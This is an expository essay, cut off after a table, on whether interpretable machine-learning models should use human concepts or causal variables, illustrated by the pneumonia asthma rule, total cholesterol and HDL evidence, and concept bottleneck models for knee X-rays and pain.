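# Should Interpretable AI Use Human Concepts or the True Causal Variables?

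## Three things a model's vocabulary can match

Interpretable artificial intelligence is the branch of machine learning that aims at systems whose workings people can follow. Some researchers build models simple enough to understand, while others try to explain finished models that nobody can read, such as large neural networks. Both groups must choose a vocabulary, the set of variables in which they state the model or the explanation. A variable is anything that can take different values, such as a patient's age, the brightness of a pixel or the activity of one unit in a network. A vocabulary can follow the concepts people already use or the quantities that cause what happens in the world. In medicine, physics and social life the two often differ, and the choice affects what a doctor, an engineer or a regulator can do with the system.

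### The asthma rule

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes two generations of models that predict death from pneumonia. The first came from a mid-1990s research project on the cost of health care. The goal was to estimate each patient's risk, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks predicted best, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a standard statistical method. (AUC is the chance that a model ranks a patient who died above a patient who survived, so random guessing scores 0.5.) A less accurate method produced plain rules, one of which was that a history of asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of death.

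Doctors consider asthma a serious danger in pneumonia. In *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, Caruana (2017) recalls that the doctors on the project nevertheless thought the rule linking asthma to a lower risk of death was probably a true pattern in the data. Hospitals admitted most asthmatics with pneumonia at once, some of them straight to intensive care. Asthmatics also watch their breathing and seek help sooner. Fast and aggressive treatment had pushed their death rate below that of other patients. A hospital that sent asthmatics home because of their low risk score would have withdrawn the treatment that produced it.

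The team chose logistic regression over the neural networks. They knew several ways to fix the asthma problem, but they worried that the networks might have learned other patterns of the same kind, for instance about pregnant women, and nobody could inspect the networks to find out.

For the second generation, Caruana and colleagues went back to one of the old datasets. It covers 14,199 patients, of whom 1,542 died, with 46 items of information on each. They trained a generalised additive model, which gives every input its own curve and adds up the results:

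risk score = baseline + f₁(age) + f₂(asthma) + … + a few terms for pairs of inputs

The score is the logarithm of the odds of death, so one extra point multiplies the odds by about 2.7. A reader can inspect each curve separately. The model was also slightly more accurate than the other methods tested on this dataset, with an AUC of 0.857 against 0.843 for logistic regression. Its asthma term again lowered the predicted risk, as did its terms for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. Nobody had noticed the latter two effects in the 1990s, and the researchers suspected they had the same origin as the asthma effect.

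The doctors' explanation is a good conjecture, but nobody could test it on these data because none of the 46 inputs records intensive care. A later cohort study, *Association between comorbid asthma and prognosis of critically ill patients*, gives some reason for caution. Among critically ill patients with severe sepsis, those with stable asthma died within 28 days at 0.65 times the rate of patients without asthma, after adjustment for other differences (95% confidence interval 0.44 to 0.97). Patients in an acute asthma attack had about four times the odds of dying in intensive care. Sepsis is a different illness, and an unmeasured factor could account for the result. Still, intensive treatment may be only part of the explanation, and the word "asthma" may cover two conditions with opposite effects on the risk of death.

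### Human concepts, causes and the model's own variables

Marconato, Passerini and Teso (2023), in *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder*, distinguish three things a model's vocabulary can match. G stands for the factors in the world that generate what we observe, H for the concepts a particular person understands and can name, and M for the machine's internal representation. In their example of a ripe apple, most people don't understand the biological processes that make it look ripe, while everyone understands "redness", which on their account does not cause the apple's appearance.

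A model's vocabulary can match human concepts, the causal variables of the domain (quantities that change the outcome when someone changes them), or the variables of the model itself (quantities inside the system that alter its output when changed). All three differ in the pneumonia model.

"Asthma" is a human concept. According to the doctors, prompt and intensive care kept asthmatics alive, but the dataset doesn't record that care. Asthma served as a proxy for the care, meaning a variable that predicts an outcome without causing it. *A Survey on Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) points out that with a column for intensive care, the model could have displayed the whole chain, from asthma to intensive care to lower risk. *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (2018) predicts that a model retrained with the missing treatment variable would probably show asthma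 by itself raising the risk.

An input can also have a familiar label but measure something else. "Heart rate" is 0 for 91% of the patients because hospital staff entered 0 whenever they did not measure the rate or assumed it was normal. No patient has a recorded value between 40 and 120. The input is therefore closer to a record of whether anyone found the heart rate alarming and, if so, how abnormal it was. A doctor who takes the label literally will misread the curve.

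The causes of a model's prediction can also differ from the causes of the patient's outcome. If the asthma entry is changed from "no" to "yes" and everything else stays the same, the predicted risk falls. An explanation that includes this causal effect is faithful because the model did use that variable, but it would be a dangerous guide to treatment.

The doctors could catch the error because the variable was named with a term they used themselves, and they had firm beliefs about what it implies. Caruana and colleagues had no doubt that the neural networks had learned the same pattern, but there it had no label that a doctor could object to.

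### What an intervention changes

In a causal graph, an arrow runs from each variable to the variables it directly affects. The doctors' account needs three arrows. One runs from asthma to intensive care, because asthma gets patients admitted there. Another runs from intensive care to death, because the care makes death less likely. The third runs directly from asthma to death, because the disease makes death more likely.

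An intervention sets a variable to a value from outside, instead of observing the value it happens to have. In the graph, this means erasing the arrows that point into the variable, fixing its value and letting everything downstream respond. P(Y | X = x) is the probability of Y among the cases where X happens to equal x, whereas P(Y | do(X = x)), in the notation of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, is the probability of Y if somebody made X equal x in every case.

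Some invented numbers show how far the two can diverge. Suppose a hospital treats 1,000 pneumonia patients and sends every asthmatic to intensive care.

| Patients | Number | Care they received | Deaths | Deaths if all had ordinary care |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With asthma | 200 | Intensive | 10 | 50 |
| Without asthma | 800 | Ordinary | 80 | 80 |

Of the 800 patients who received ordinary care, 80 died, so P(death | care = ordinary) is 10%. If the hospital gave everyone ordinary care, 130 of the 1,000 would die, so P(death | do(care = ordinary)) is 13%. The gap is much wider for asthmatics, of whom 5% died on record but 25% would die under ordinary care. A model trained on these records would assign asthmatics half the risk of other patients, which matches the records. The 50 deaths in the last column are not in the data, because no asthmatic received ordinary care. That figure has to come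 from medical knowledge or from an experiment, and Caruana and colleagues note that experiments on patients' care are usually unethical.

Which variable one sets also matters. Given this hospital's usual practices, asthma does lower a patient's risk, through the care it brings. If care is held fixed at "ordinary", asthma raises the risk from 10% to 25%. An admission decision sets the care, so the hospital needed to know the effect of care.

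*Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites* attributes the mistake to the choice of question. The project was meant to estimate how likely a patient was to survive at home, but the records showed survival with usual inpatient care. The original researchers had openly assumed that the two likelihoods would be close for low-risk patients, but for asthmatics they were far apart. This seems the better explanation, because a more readable model makes the error easier to spot but still predicts survival with inpatient care.

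### Five tasks of oversight

Oversight includes at least five tasks: predicting how a system will behave in new conditions, detecting its faults, correcting it, judging whether its outcomes are good, and letting the people it affects contest a decision.

Prediction in new conditions depends most on causes. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) treats the asthma pattern as a shortcut that would not carry over to deployment or to another environment. The pattern would fail at a hospital with different admission habits, and at the original hospital once it began to act on the scores. Even a model without such shortcuts may not help patients. *Evaluating Prediction Model Impact Using Observational Data* (2026) explains that accurate risk estimates do not establish a benefit, because clinicians may modify a recommendation and the treatment they intend may never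 take place.

People found faults in the pneumonia case by comparing a curve with what they already believed. That comparison takes time when a model has dozens or thousands of curves. *Data Science with LLMs and Interpretable Models* (2024) uses a language model, GPT-4, for part of the search, giving it descriptions of the pneumonia curves one at a time and asking it to point out anything surprising or contrary to known causes.

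An expert can correct the additive model by setting the asthma term to zero or redrawing it so that asthma raises the score. *Interpretability, Then What?* (2022) used an editing tool to set the term to zero, which left asthmatics with an average predicted risk. It calls the edit conservative, since their true risk without special care may well be higher. Caruana warns that deleting the asthma column before training does not solve the problem. Other inputs, such as wheezing, can carry part of the same pattern, and the expert then has no asthma curve left to repair.

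Whether a prediction leads to a good outcome depends on how it is used. Caruana gives the example of an insurer that must set money aside for future care. The insurer wants to know what will happen under usual treatment, so the low risk score for asthma patients is useful to it. If a hospital used the same score to decide whom to admit, a patient could die. To tell these uses apart, a person has to know what decision the score will inform and what is at stake for the patient.

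To contest a decision, someone with no training has to understand it. An asthmatic whom the hospital sends home has good reason to object, because her low score reflects the care asthmatics usually get, which the hospital is now refusing her. But she can raise that objection only if she learns, in a word she knows, that asthma lowered her score.

### The case for each vocabulary

The argument for human concepts starts from the user. *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries* (Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) requires that a user be able to predict the model's outputs, and that the model's variables mean what the user means by them, so that "red" in the model matches "red" for the person. The user can then check the model against everything they already know, as the doctors did with their knowledge of asthma. Concept bottleneck models, which compute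 their answers from a list of human concepts, are based on this idea. Its weak point is the second condition. The heart-rate column shows how easily a variable's meaning can differ from its name. People also understand different concepts. Marconato and colleagues observe that "intraepithelial" may be essential to a doctor and meaningless to the patient.

Matching the model's own variables is the better choice for anyone who wants to know what a system is actually doing. Moran and Aragam (2026), in *Towards Interpretable Deep Generative Models via Causal Representation Learning*, caution that explanations built after training may not reflect what the model computes, and they cite a proof that many such methods do no better than random guessing at inferring a model's behaviour. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, sort the evidence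 by strength. If a researcher can read "asthma" off a network's internal activity with a simple classifier, she has found an association, but the network may not use that information. If she alters the activity and the risk score changes, she has shown an effect under the conditions she tested, but not that she has found *the* mechanism. It is harder still to show that a different internal state would have changed the score for a particular patient, and researchers mostly cannot verify such claims without controlled supervision. The structure they do find may not match any existing word.

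A theorem supports using causal variables. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024) proves that any agent that stays within a fixed distance of the best possible performance, across a large enough set of changes in its conditions, must have learned an approximate causal model of the process behind its data. The theorem does not show that people could read this model, and a domain may have more than one correct set of causal variables. Using causal variables can also make predictions less accurate. According to *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention* (2026), clinical models commonly give blood-pressure drugs a coefficient with the opposite sign to their causal effect, presumably because doctors prescribe the drugs to people already at risk. Fixing the coefficient at its causal value makes the model worse at predicting what happens under current practice.

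Causal representation learning, the field that tries to recover the hidden causes of data, generally assumes that these causes are things people have names for, as Joshi and colleagues describe it. In *Learning Interpretable Concepts*, Rajendran, Buchholz and colleagues (2024) see no obvious reason to expect this. The true generative factors may also be too many to learn, whereas the concepts people want are far fewer and keep changing. A century ago, for example, nobody had the concept of a mobile phone. Rajendran and colleagues propose to recover only the chosen concepts. If 1,000 factors generate the data, standard methods need roughly 1,000 datasets from different conditions to recover them all. Recovering five concepts takes about seven datasets, provided that each concept corresponds to a direction in the model's internal space and the datasets vary enough. The method recovers the value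 of each concept but doesn't show which concept affects which, a drawback for anyone who plans to intervene.

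## Cholesterol: a medical measure that mixes several causes

Cholesterol is a fatty substance that travels through the blood inside particles called lipoproteins. Total cholesterol, one of the best-known numbers in medicine, is the sum of what the different kinds of particle carry. Low-density lipoprotein (LDL) usually carries the largest share, high-density lipoprotein (HDL) carries much of the rest, and particles rich in triglycerides, another kind of fat, carry the remainder. Laboratories can measure the total well, but nobody can predict how a change in it will affect a patient's heart without knowing which part changed.

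### One number, many interventions

Spirtes and Scheines (2004), in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, tell a story about researchers who notice that people with high cholesterol get more heart disease. The researchers recommend low-cholesterol diets, unaware that one component of cholesterol, LDL, causes heart disease and another, HDL, prevents it. Different diets lower LDL and HDL in different proportions, so experiments with different diets give different results. Spirtes and Scheines call this an ambiguous manipulation, meaning an intervention that sets one variable without determining the values of the underlying variables that cause the outcome.

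Suppose that a patient's risk score depends on LDL and HDL as follows:

change in risk = 0.5 × (change in LDL) − 0.5 × (change in HDL)

Any changes in LDL and HDL that add up to 10 will raise total cholesterol by 10. If only LDL rises, risk goes up by 5. If LDL and HDL each rise by 5, risk stays the same. If only HDL rises, risk goes down by 5. The change in risk can also fall outside this range. For example, raising LDL by 20 while lowering HDL by 10 also adds 10 to the total, but it raises risk by 15.

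Spirtes and Scheines make the same point with invented probabilities:

| HDL | LDL | Total cholesterol | Chance of heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low | 40% |
| High | Low | Medium | 10% |
| Low | High | Medium | 80% |
| High | High | High | 30% |

In their population, 20% of people have high HDL and 40% have high LDL, independently of each other, so about 48% get heart disease. Setting everyone's total to "medium" could cut that to 10% or raise it to 80%, depending on how it is done. Among people who already have a medium total, the rate is 61%, because that group is a mix in which most people have high LDL. Neither way of setting everyone's total to medium would produce that rate.

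If we are asked how a medium total affects heart disease, Spirtes and Scheines think we could honestly report both figures, weight them by our beliefs about the underlying variables, or answer "can't tell". It would be misleading to present one figure as the only one, as a randomised trial would.

### Why better data do not help

A more accurate blood test would not remove the ambiguity, because the same total can come from different mixes of LDL and HDL. Randomisation would not remove it either, although it deals with confounding, in which a third factor, such as age, influences both the supposed cause and the outcome. If researchers randomly assign patients to a cholesterol-lowering diet, the difference they find between the groups is a real effect of that diet, but the results would not show that another diet with the same effect on the total could have the opposite effect on the outcome.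 Dong (2022), in *Well-Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice*, stresses that the ambiguity would persist in a trial with no confounding and no random error. Statistical adjustment also fails, because once an analyst holds LDL fixed, a change in the total is just a change in HDL.

Whether a variable is ambiguous depends on the outcome being studied. Spirtes and Scheines also consider a hypothetical world in which heart disease depends only on the sum of LDL and HDL. Both combinations that produce a medium total then have the same effect on the heart, so total cholesterol is a good causal variable for heart disease. It would still be ambiguous for a disease that only HDL causes.

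An ambiguous variable can also mislead programs that search data for causal structure. Many of these programs infer that two variables both cause a third if the two are unrelated overall but become related among cases that share the same value of the third. For example, suppose smoke and faulty wiring both set off a fire alarm but are unrelated to each other. They become related among cases where the alarm is ringing, because the absence of smoke then makes faulty wiring more likely.

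*Variable Definition and Independent Components* (Casini, Moneta and Capasso, 2021) applies this rule to total cholesterol. In its example, HDL causes one disease, LDL causes another, and the two vary independently, so the diseases are unrelated in the population as a whole. Among patients with the same total, however, a patient without the HDL disease probably has low HDL, and therefore high LDL and a greater chance of the LDL disease. A program given only the total and the two diseases will infer that the diseases cause the cholesterol, which is backwards, and that changing the total affects neither disease. Yet in Spirtes and Scheines's numbers, raising HDL from low to high increases the chance of the HDL disease from 20% to 90%.

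Casini and colleagues propose a way to detect this mistake. Their method splits the data into independent sources of random variation. A sum, unlike an ordinary effect, has no variation beyond what its parts contribute. If all the variation in total cholesterol also shows up in one disease or the other, the total is probably a sum of separate causes. The method needs data that do not follow a bell curve, and it is conclusive only if the data include effects of each part. Measurement error would make it harder to use on real blood tests, because the error adds variation to the total that does not come from its parts.

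### Choosing variables fit for intervention

The philosopher James Woodward has drawn up criteria for choosing the variables of a causal model. Rice (2024), in *A Model-Based Approach to the Problem of Variable Choice*, lists seven of them:

- There is a clear answer to what would happen if someone changed the variable.
- Changing it has unambiguous effects on the other variables of interest.
- It is possible, at least in principle, to change it independently of the others.
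- Once a variable's direct causes are known, variables that it does not affect tell us nothing more about it.
- The causal relationships come as close as possible to being deterministic.
- These relationships hold up when background conditions change.
- The resulting graph correctly shows what depends on what.

Total cholesterol fails the second criterion for heart disease. It also fails the third if the model includes LDL and HDL, since nobody can change a sum while holding its parts fixed. Rice accepts the criteria for causal models but points out that scientists also build models for other purposes, and that the available measurements and techniques limit their choice. Someone who wants only a forecast, like the insurer in the pneumonia case, may do well enough with total cholesterol if the records contain no finer measurements.

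Some epidemiologists turn the first two criteria into a strict requirement that interventions be well defined. Dong discusses the best-known example, a 2008 paper in which Miguel Hernán and Sarah Taubman argued that exercise and dieting could reduce obesity equally and still lead to different death rates. They concluded that "the effect of obesity" has no definite meaning and that policymakers should ask about exercise and diet instead.

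Dong objects that results can differ for two reasons. The variable may lump together things with different effects, as total cholesterol does. Or the interventions may be "ham-handed", affecting the outcome by some route other than the variable. Exercise, for example, may prolong life in ways unrelated to weight. Obesity could then still have one definite effect on mortality, which researchers could try to recover by subtracting exercise's direct effect. Pearl (2018), in *Does Obesity Shorten Life?*, likewise denies that consistency is an assumption that can fail from one problem to the next. He treats it as a theorem of his causal logic that a patient who happened to take a treatment and recovered would also have recovered if an ideal experiment had given it to him.

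Dong's distinction seems right, and it settles the case of total cholesterol, where even an ideal intervention is ambiguous. Whether obesity is ambiguous in the same way depends on how body fat causes disease, which physiologists are still investigating. The history of HDL shows that it can also be hard to tell in practice whether the problem is the variable or the intervention.

### The evidence on HDL

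The obvious fix is to replace total cholesterol with LDL and HDL. In 2004, that would have looked like replacing a crude human concept with the true causes. People with more HDL have fewer heart attacks. An increase of one standard deviation, a common measure of how much people differ, is associated with about 38% lower odds of a heart attack.

*Plasma HDL cholesterol and risk of myocardial infarction* (Voight et al., 2012) used Mendelian randomisation to test whether HDL itself affects the risk of heart attack. Parents pass on their gene variants at random, so comparing people with and without a variant that raises HDL is somewhat like running a lifelong randomised trial. The comparison is fair as long as the variant affects the heart only through HDL.

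They began with a variant of the gene LIPG that raises HDL and that about 2.6% of people carry. They compared 20,913 people who had had heart attacks with 95,407 who had not. If HDL protected the heart as the observational figures suggested, carriers should have had a 13% lower risk. *CANHEART* reports an odds ratio of 0.99 (95% confidence interval 0.88 to 1.11), which is practically no difference. In a second analysis, described in *High HDL-Cholesterol Paradox*, the team combined 14 common variants into a score and compared 12,482 cases with 41,331 controls. A genetic increase in HDL of one standard deviation gave an odds ratio of 0.93 (0.68 to 1.26). A similar score for LDL gave 2.13 (1.69 to 2.69), so the genetic evidence strongly supported LDL as a cause.

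The HDL result leaves room for a moderate benefit, although the confidence interval for the genetic score rules out the observational figure of 0.62. The LIPG variant may also be a less specific test of HDL than it seemed in 2012. *Endothelial lipase mediates efficient lipolysis of triglyceride-rich lipoproteins* uses data on several hundred thousand people and links reduced LIPG function to higher levels of triglyceride-rich particles. If those particles harm the heart, they could have hidden some benefit from HDL.

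According to *HDL Is Not Dead Yet*, a rare variant of the gene SCARB1 raises HDL and is associated with more heart disease, while two common variants that reduce the activity of the protein CETP raise HDL and are associated with less. Carriers of certain ABCA1 mutations have low HDL without extra heart disease. "Raise HDL" therefore also looks like an ambiguous manipulation.

Drug companies had meanwhile tried to raise HDL directly. Torcetrapib blocks CETP, which moves cholesterol from HDL to other lipoproteins. In the ILLUMINATE trial, researchers randomly assigned 15,067 high-risk patients to take atorvastatin, a standard LDL-lowering drug, either alone or with torcetrapib. *Cholesteryl ester transfer protein inhibitors* reports that torcetrapib raised HDL by 72%, from 49 to 83 milligrams per decilitre. It also lowered LDL by 25%. If LDL harms and HDL protects, both changes should have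 helped patients.

Instead, the rate of major cardiovascular events was 25% higher with torcetrapib, and the death rate was 58% higher. The investigators stopped the trial early, after a median follow-up of 550 days. *Improving Assessment of Drug Safety Through Proteomics* reports absolute increases of 1.2 percentage points for cardiovascular events and 0.4 points for deaths.

However, torcetrapib changed more than cholesterol. It also raised systolic blood pressure by 5.4 millimetres of mercury and increased aldosterone, a hormone that makes the body retain salt. *Beyond Body Weight*, a recent review of drug development, attributes the deaths to such side effects. *High-Density Lipoprotein* considers this unlikely, because the side effects would have had to outweigh the large benefits expected from both lower LDL and higher HDL to cause net harm. But that argument assumes that raising HDL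 has a very large benefit, so it is weaker evidence against a smaller one.

Dalcetrapib, a weaker drug of the same type, provides a better test. It did not raise blood pressure, and *HDL, Atherosclerosis, and Emerging Therapies* reports that it raised HDL by 31 to 40% without changing LDL but brought no cardiovascular benefit. *Evidence-based goals in LDL-C reduction* describes two large trials in which adding niacin, a vitamin that raises HDL, to statins reduced neither cardiovascular disease nor deaths. The review suggests that niacin may have harmful side effects or that the added HDL may not have worked as HDL should.

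Together, the genetic studies and the trials make it unlikely that raising HDL cholesterol by itself does much to protect the heart. HDL particles may still help in ways that the amount of cholesterol inside them doesn't measure well. The best simple correction to the earlier sum is to set HDL's effect to zero. Each row below raises total cholesterol by 10.

| Change in LDL | Change in HDL | Change in risk if HDL protects | Change in risk if HDL has no effect |
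|---|---|---|---|
| +10 | 0 | +5 | +5 |
| +5 | +5 | 0 | +2.5 |
| +2 | +8 | −3 | +1 |
| 0 | +10 | −5 | 0 |

Total cholesterol is still ambiguous in the last column, though the range is narrower. The third row matters most to a doctor, because a treatment that raises LDL a little and HDL a lot looks beneficial under the old hypothesis but harmful under the new one.

### What doctors measure in 2026

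Cardiologists refined their vocabulary again in March 2026, when the American College of Cardiology, the American Heart Association and nine other medical associations issued a new guideline (American College of Cardiology, *ACC/AHA Issue Updated Guideline for Managing Lipids, Cholesterol*, 2026). Its title refers to "dyslipidemia", meaning abnormal levels of fats or lipoproteins in the blood, whereas the 2018 version was about "blood cholesterol". The American Heart Association's *2026 Guideline on the Management of Dyslipidemia* (2026) attributes the change to a growing understanding of harmful particles other than LDL, including triglyceride-rich remnants and lipoprotein(a), a particle similar to LDL.

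Apolipoprotein B, or apoB, is one of the newer measures. Each LDL particle carries one molecule of this protein, as does every other particle that can deposit cholesterol in artery walls. An apoB test therefore counts these particles, while an LDL cholesterol test measures the cholesterol that LDL particles carry. Two patients with the same LDL cholesterol can have different numbers of particles.

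ApoB has not displaced LDL cholesterol, though. The National Lipid Association's *2026 ACC/AHA/Multisociety Dyslipidemia Guideline Released* (2026) notes that the guideline restores target levels for LDL cholesterol. According to a summary by the medical reference service epocrates, the guideline gives its strongest class of recommendation to testing lipoprotein(a) once in every adult. Its recommendation for apoB is one step weaker, and doctors may consider the test for patients who have reached their cholesterol targets but remain at risk.

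Trials also continue to support lowering LDL cholesterol. In VESALIUS-CV, patients who had never had a heart attack or stroke benefited from bringing it below 55 milligrams per decilitre. Commentators quoted in the American College of Cardiology's *ACC, AHA Release New Clinical Guideline For Managing Dyslipidemia* (2026) want future versions of the guideline to adopt that target for all patients with arterial disease.

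### Editing an ambiguous variable

Suppose a hospital trains a risk model on Spirtes and Scheines's invented population, with total cholesterol as its only input. The model predicts a 40% chance of heart disease for a low total, 61% for a medium one and 30% for a high one. These predictions are correct for people drawn at random from each group. A doctor changes a patient's total from "medium" to "high" on the screen and sees the predicted risk fall by half. If the patient's HDL was already high, the only way to make that change in her body is to raise her LDL, which would triple her real risk from 10% to 30%.

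The doctor's edit is harmless if she is correcting a typing error, because the patient belongs to the other group and the model's figure for that group is the right one to use. The edit becomes a problem when she takes it as a guide to treatment, as with the asthma entry in the pneumonia model. The two edits look identical on the screen, as they will to a radiologist who corrects a concept such as "bone spur" in a model that reads X-rays.

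One remedy is to split the variable into LDL and HDL, so that the doctor has to say which she means. Another is to have her name the treatment, because a particular drug at a particular dose is far less ambiguous than "lower cholesterol". A system could also show the full range of outcomes that fit the edit. However, Dong observes that coarse variables are easier to measure and cover more cases, and thinks scientists can keep them as long as the differences they leave out are small enough for the purpose.

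The finer variables may also be wrong. An engineer building a heart model from the true causal variables in 2004 would have included HDL as a protective factor, and might have forced the model to treat it as one. The model would then have predicted a large benefit from torcetrapib. "The true causal variables" are always somebody's current hypothesis, and in some domains several sets may serve equally well. Some hypotheses have stronger support than others, however. Observational studies, genetic studies and drug trials all point to LDL as a cause of heart disease, while the case for HDL rested mainly on observational studies. An overseer who knows what kind of evidence supports each variable can judge how far to trust an edit to it.

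## Knee X-rays: radiologists' grades and patients' pain

When doctors X-ray a painful knee, radiologists grade the damage they see from 0 to 4. The grade often doesn't match the patient's pain. Two papers co-written by the computer scientist Emma Pierson, from 2020 and 2021, describe models trained on the same American collection of knee X-rays. The 2020 model predicts the radiologists' grade from features that radiologists name, such as bone spurs. The 2021 model predicts the pain that patients report and can use any pattern in the image.

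The X-rays come from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a publicly funded study of 4,796 people aged 45 to 79 who had or were at risk of knee osteoarthritis, in which the joint's cartilage gradually breaks down. Both papers used 36,369 observations from 4,172 of these people, with each observation covering one knee at one visit. Each paper held out 11,320 X-rays for testing, from 1,295 patients whose data were not used to develop the models.

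### The Kellgren-Lawrence grade

Kellgren and Lawrence developed their grading system in white British populations and published it in 1957. Kellgren had earlier studied rheumatism among coal miners in north-west England. The World Health Organization adopted the system as the standard in 1961. *Review of CNN-Based Approaches for Preprocessing, Segmentation and Classification of Knee Osteoarthritis* describes the five levels roughly as follows.

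| Grade | Severity | What the radiologist sees |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Normal | No narrowing of the joint space, no other changes |
| 1 | Doubtful | Doubtful narrowing, possibly small bone spurs |
| 2 | Mild | Clear bone spurs, possibly narrowing |
| 3 | Moderate | Moderate spurs, definite narrowing, some sclerosis |
| 4 | Severe | Large spurs, marked narrowing, severe sclerosis, deformed bone ends |

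The joint space is the gap between the bones, and it shrinks as cartilage wears away. Bone spurs, or osteophytes, are outgrowths at the edge of the joint, and sclerosis is a hardening of the bone beneath the cartilage.

Radiologists grade knee X-rays by eye, whereas a laboratory can measure cholesterol. Irfan, Khatim and colleagues (2026) write in *Knee-xRAI* that the grade is poorly reproducible across readers and that a difference of one level can change a patient's treatment. In the Osteoarthritis Initiative, two radiologists graded every X-ray, and a third settled certain kinds of disagreement.

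### A model built from radiologists' concepts

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, revived an older idea for making image models readable. Their model has two stages:

concept scores = g(X-ray)

grade = f(concept scores)

The concept stage, g, is an image-recognition network with one layer cut down to ten units, each of which learns to match one clinical concept. The grading stage, f, is a much smaller network that computes the grade from those ten numbers. It never receives the X-ray, so the image can affect the grade only through the concepts, which is why the design is called a "bottleneck".

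The ten concepts cover bone spurs at four places in the knee, sclerosis at the same four places, and narrowing on the inner and outer sides. Radiologists had scored 18 features, but Koh and colleagues dropped eight, including cysts, because each was absent from at least 95% of the training X-rays and keeping them had made the predicted grades worse. For most of the features, radiologists had scored only participants who reached grade 2 in at least one knee at some visit, so the researchers entered zeros for everyone else. As a result, the concepts could not distinguish most grade 0 knees from grade 1 knees. The researchers therefore merged the two grades, and the model's scale runs from 0 to 3.

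They compared three ways of training the two stages:

- **Independent.** The concept stage learns to predict the concepts from X-rays. Separately, the grading stage learns to compute the grade from the values radiologists recorded.
- **Sequential.** The concept stage learns as before, and the grading stage then learns from its predictions, mistakes included.
- **Joint.** Both stages learn together, by minimising (error in the grade) + λ × (error in the concepts).

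In joint training, λ sets how much weight the concepts get. When λ is close to zero, the result is an ordinary network whose ten units can stand for anything. When λ is very large, joint training amounts to sequential training.

Koh and colleagues measured the error as a root mean square, which gives the typical size of a mistake and weights large mistakes more heavily. It was 0.418 of a grade for the sequential and joint models and 0.435 for the independent one. An ordinary network of the same shape, trained without concepts, had an error of 0.441. The sequential model matched that network with about a quarter of the data. Making a model predict the grade from human concepts therefore did not reduce accuracy on this task. Radiologists use these same features to decide the grade, so a model that identifies the features accurately has nearly all the information it needs to predict it.

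Koh and colleagues also used simple classifiers, known as probes, to look for the ten concepts inside the ordinary network after training. The probes were less accurate than the bottleneck models, with an average error of 0.68 compared with 0.53. A developer who knows in advance which concepts doctors will ask about does better to train the model on them than to probe for them afterwards.

### Correcting a concept

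A radiologist can correct a bottleneck model while using it. Suppose, to keep the arithmetic short, that the grading stage were a simple sum with invented weights:

grade = 0.8 × narrowing + 0.4 × spurs + 0.3 × sclerosis

For one knee, the concept stage predicts 1 for narrowing, 2 for spurs and 0 for sclerosis, which gives a grade of 1.6. The radiologist sees that the supposed spur is a flaw in the image and sets its score to 0. The grading stage then recalculates the grade as 0.8, whereas an ordinary network has no spur score for her to change.

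Koh and colleagues simulated the corrections instead of having radiologists make them. They replaced the model's concept scores with the values in the study's records, in a fixed order starting with the most useful concept. Correcting two concepts reduced the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. Most of the recorded values came from a single radiologist, whereas two or more had agreed on the grades. Koh and colleagues took this as a hint that one radiologist working with the model might outperform either alone, though they wanted more careful studies with people to confirm it. The simulation treats every recorded value as correct, but a radiologist will sometimes replace a right score with a wrong one.

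The training method affects how well correction works. Before any correction, the independent model was the least accurate of the three. After all ten concepts were corrected, it was the most accurate, because its grading stage had learned from radiologists' values. In a joint model with λ set to only 0.01, substituting the true values slightly increased the error. That model's "bone spur" unit matched actual bone spurs poorly, much as "heart rate" in the pneumonia data did not really record heart rates. Concept scores can also carry information beyond what their names suggest, a problem called leakage.

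Like the cholesterol edit, a correction on the screen does not show what would happen if a surgeon removed the spur. Koh and colleagues give the example of swelling, which could predict arthritis very well even though making a knee swell would not cause arthritis. If a surgeon did shave off a spur, the next X-ray might well get a lower grade, since spurs are part of the grade's definition, but the patient could be in as much pain as before.

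Koh and colleagues recommend their method for tasks that people have defined in terms of standard concepts, and grading knees is such a task. Unlike pain, a knee's grade is something doctors defined using human concepts, so those concepts are also the variables that determine it.

### Training on pain instead

Black patients in the Osteoarthritis Initiative reported much more pain than others. In the test data, 58% of their observations counted as severe pain, compared with 38% overall. Their arthritis might be worse, or something outside the knee, such as stress, might make the same damage hurt more. The cause affects the choice of treatment, since surgery and physical therapy treat the knee, while psychological and social support address causes outside it.

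Earlier researchers compared patients with the same Kellgren-Lawrence grade and found that most of the racial gap in pain remained. They concluded that its causes were largely outside the knee. In 2021, Pierson and colleagues challenged that reasoning because it holds only if the grade captures everything in the knee that causes pain. The scale was developed decades ago in white British populations and might miss some of those causes.

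The researchers trained an image network on 25,049 X-rays from 2,877 patients to predict each knee's pain score. The score comes from a questionnaire and runs from 0 for extreme pain to 100 for none, with 86.1 or lower counting as severe. To steer the network towards medically meaningful patterns, they also trained it to predict the grade and the 18 radiological features, but they did not require it to base its pain prediction on them. The network received only X-rays as input, and the researchers used race and income afterwards to compare groups. Stanford HAI's *A Better Measuring Stick* (2021), an article from the university's institute for human-centred AI, gives the mistaken impression that race and income were inputs too.

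For that comparison they fitted an equation to the test data:

pain score = a + b × (patient is Black) + c × (severity of arthritis)

Here b is the gap in pain between Black patients and other patients whose arthritis is equally severe. Without the severity term, the gap was 10.6 points. When severity was measured by the Kellgren-Lawrence grade, the gap shrank to 9.7 points, so the grade accounted for 9% of it (95% confidence interval 3% to 16%). When severity was measured by the network's score, the gap shrank to 6.1 points, so the score accounted for 43% (33% to 56%). The team repeated the analysis for patients with low incomes and for those without a college degree.

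| Gap in pain by | Points, unadjusted | Points left after grade | Points left after network's score | Share explained by grade | Share explained by network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 10.6 | 9.7 | 6.1 | 9% | 43% |
| Income | 4.2 | 3.5 | 2.9 | 16% | 32% |
| Education | 5.3 | 4.9 | 3.7 | 8% | 30% |

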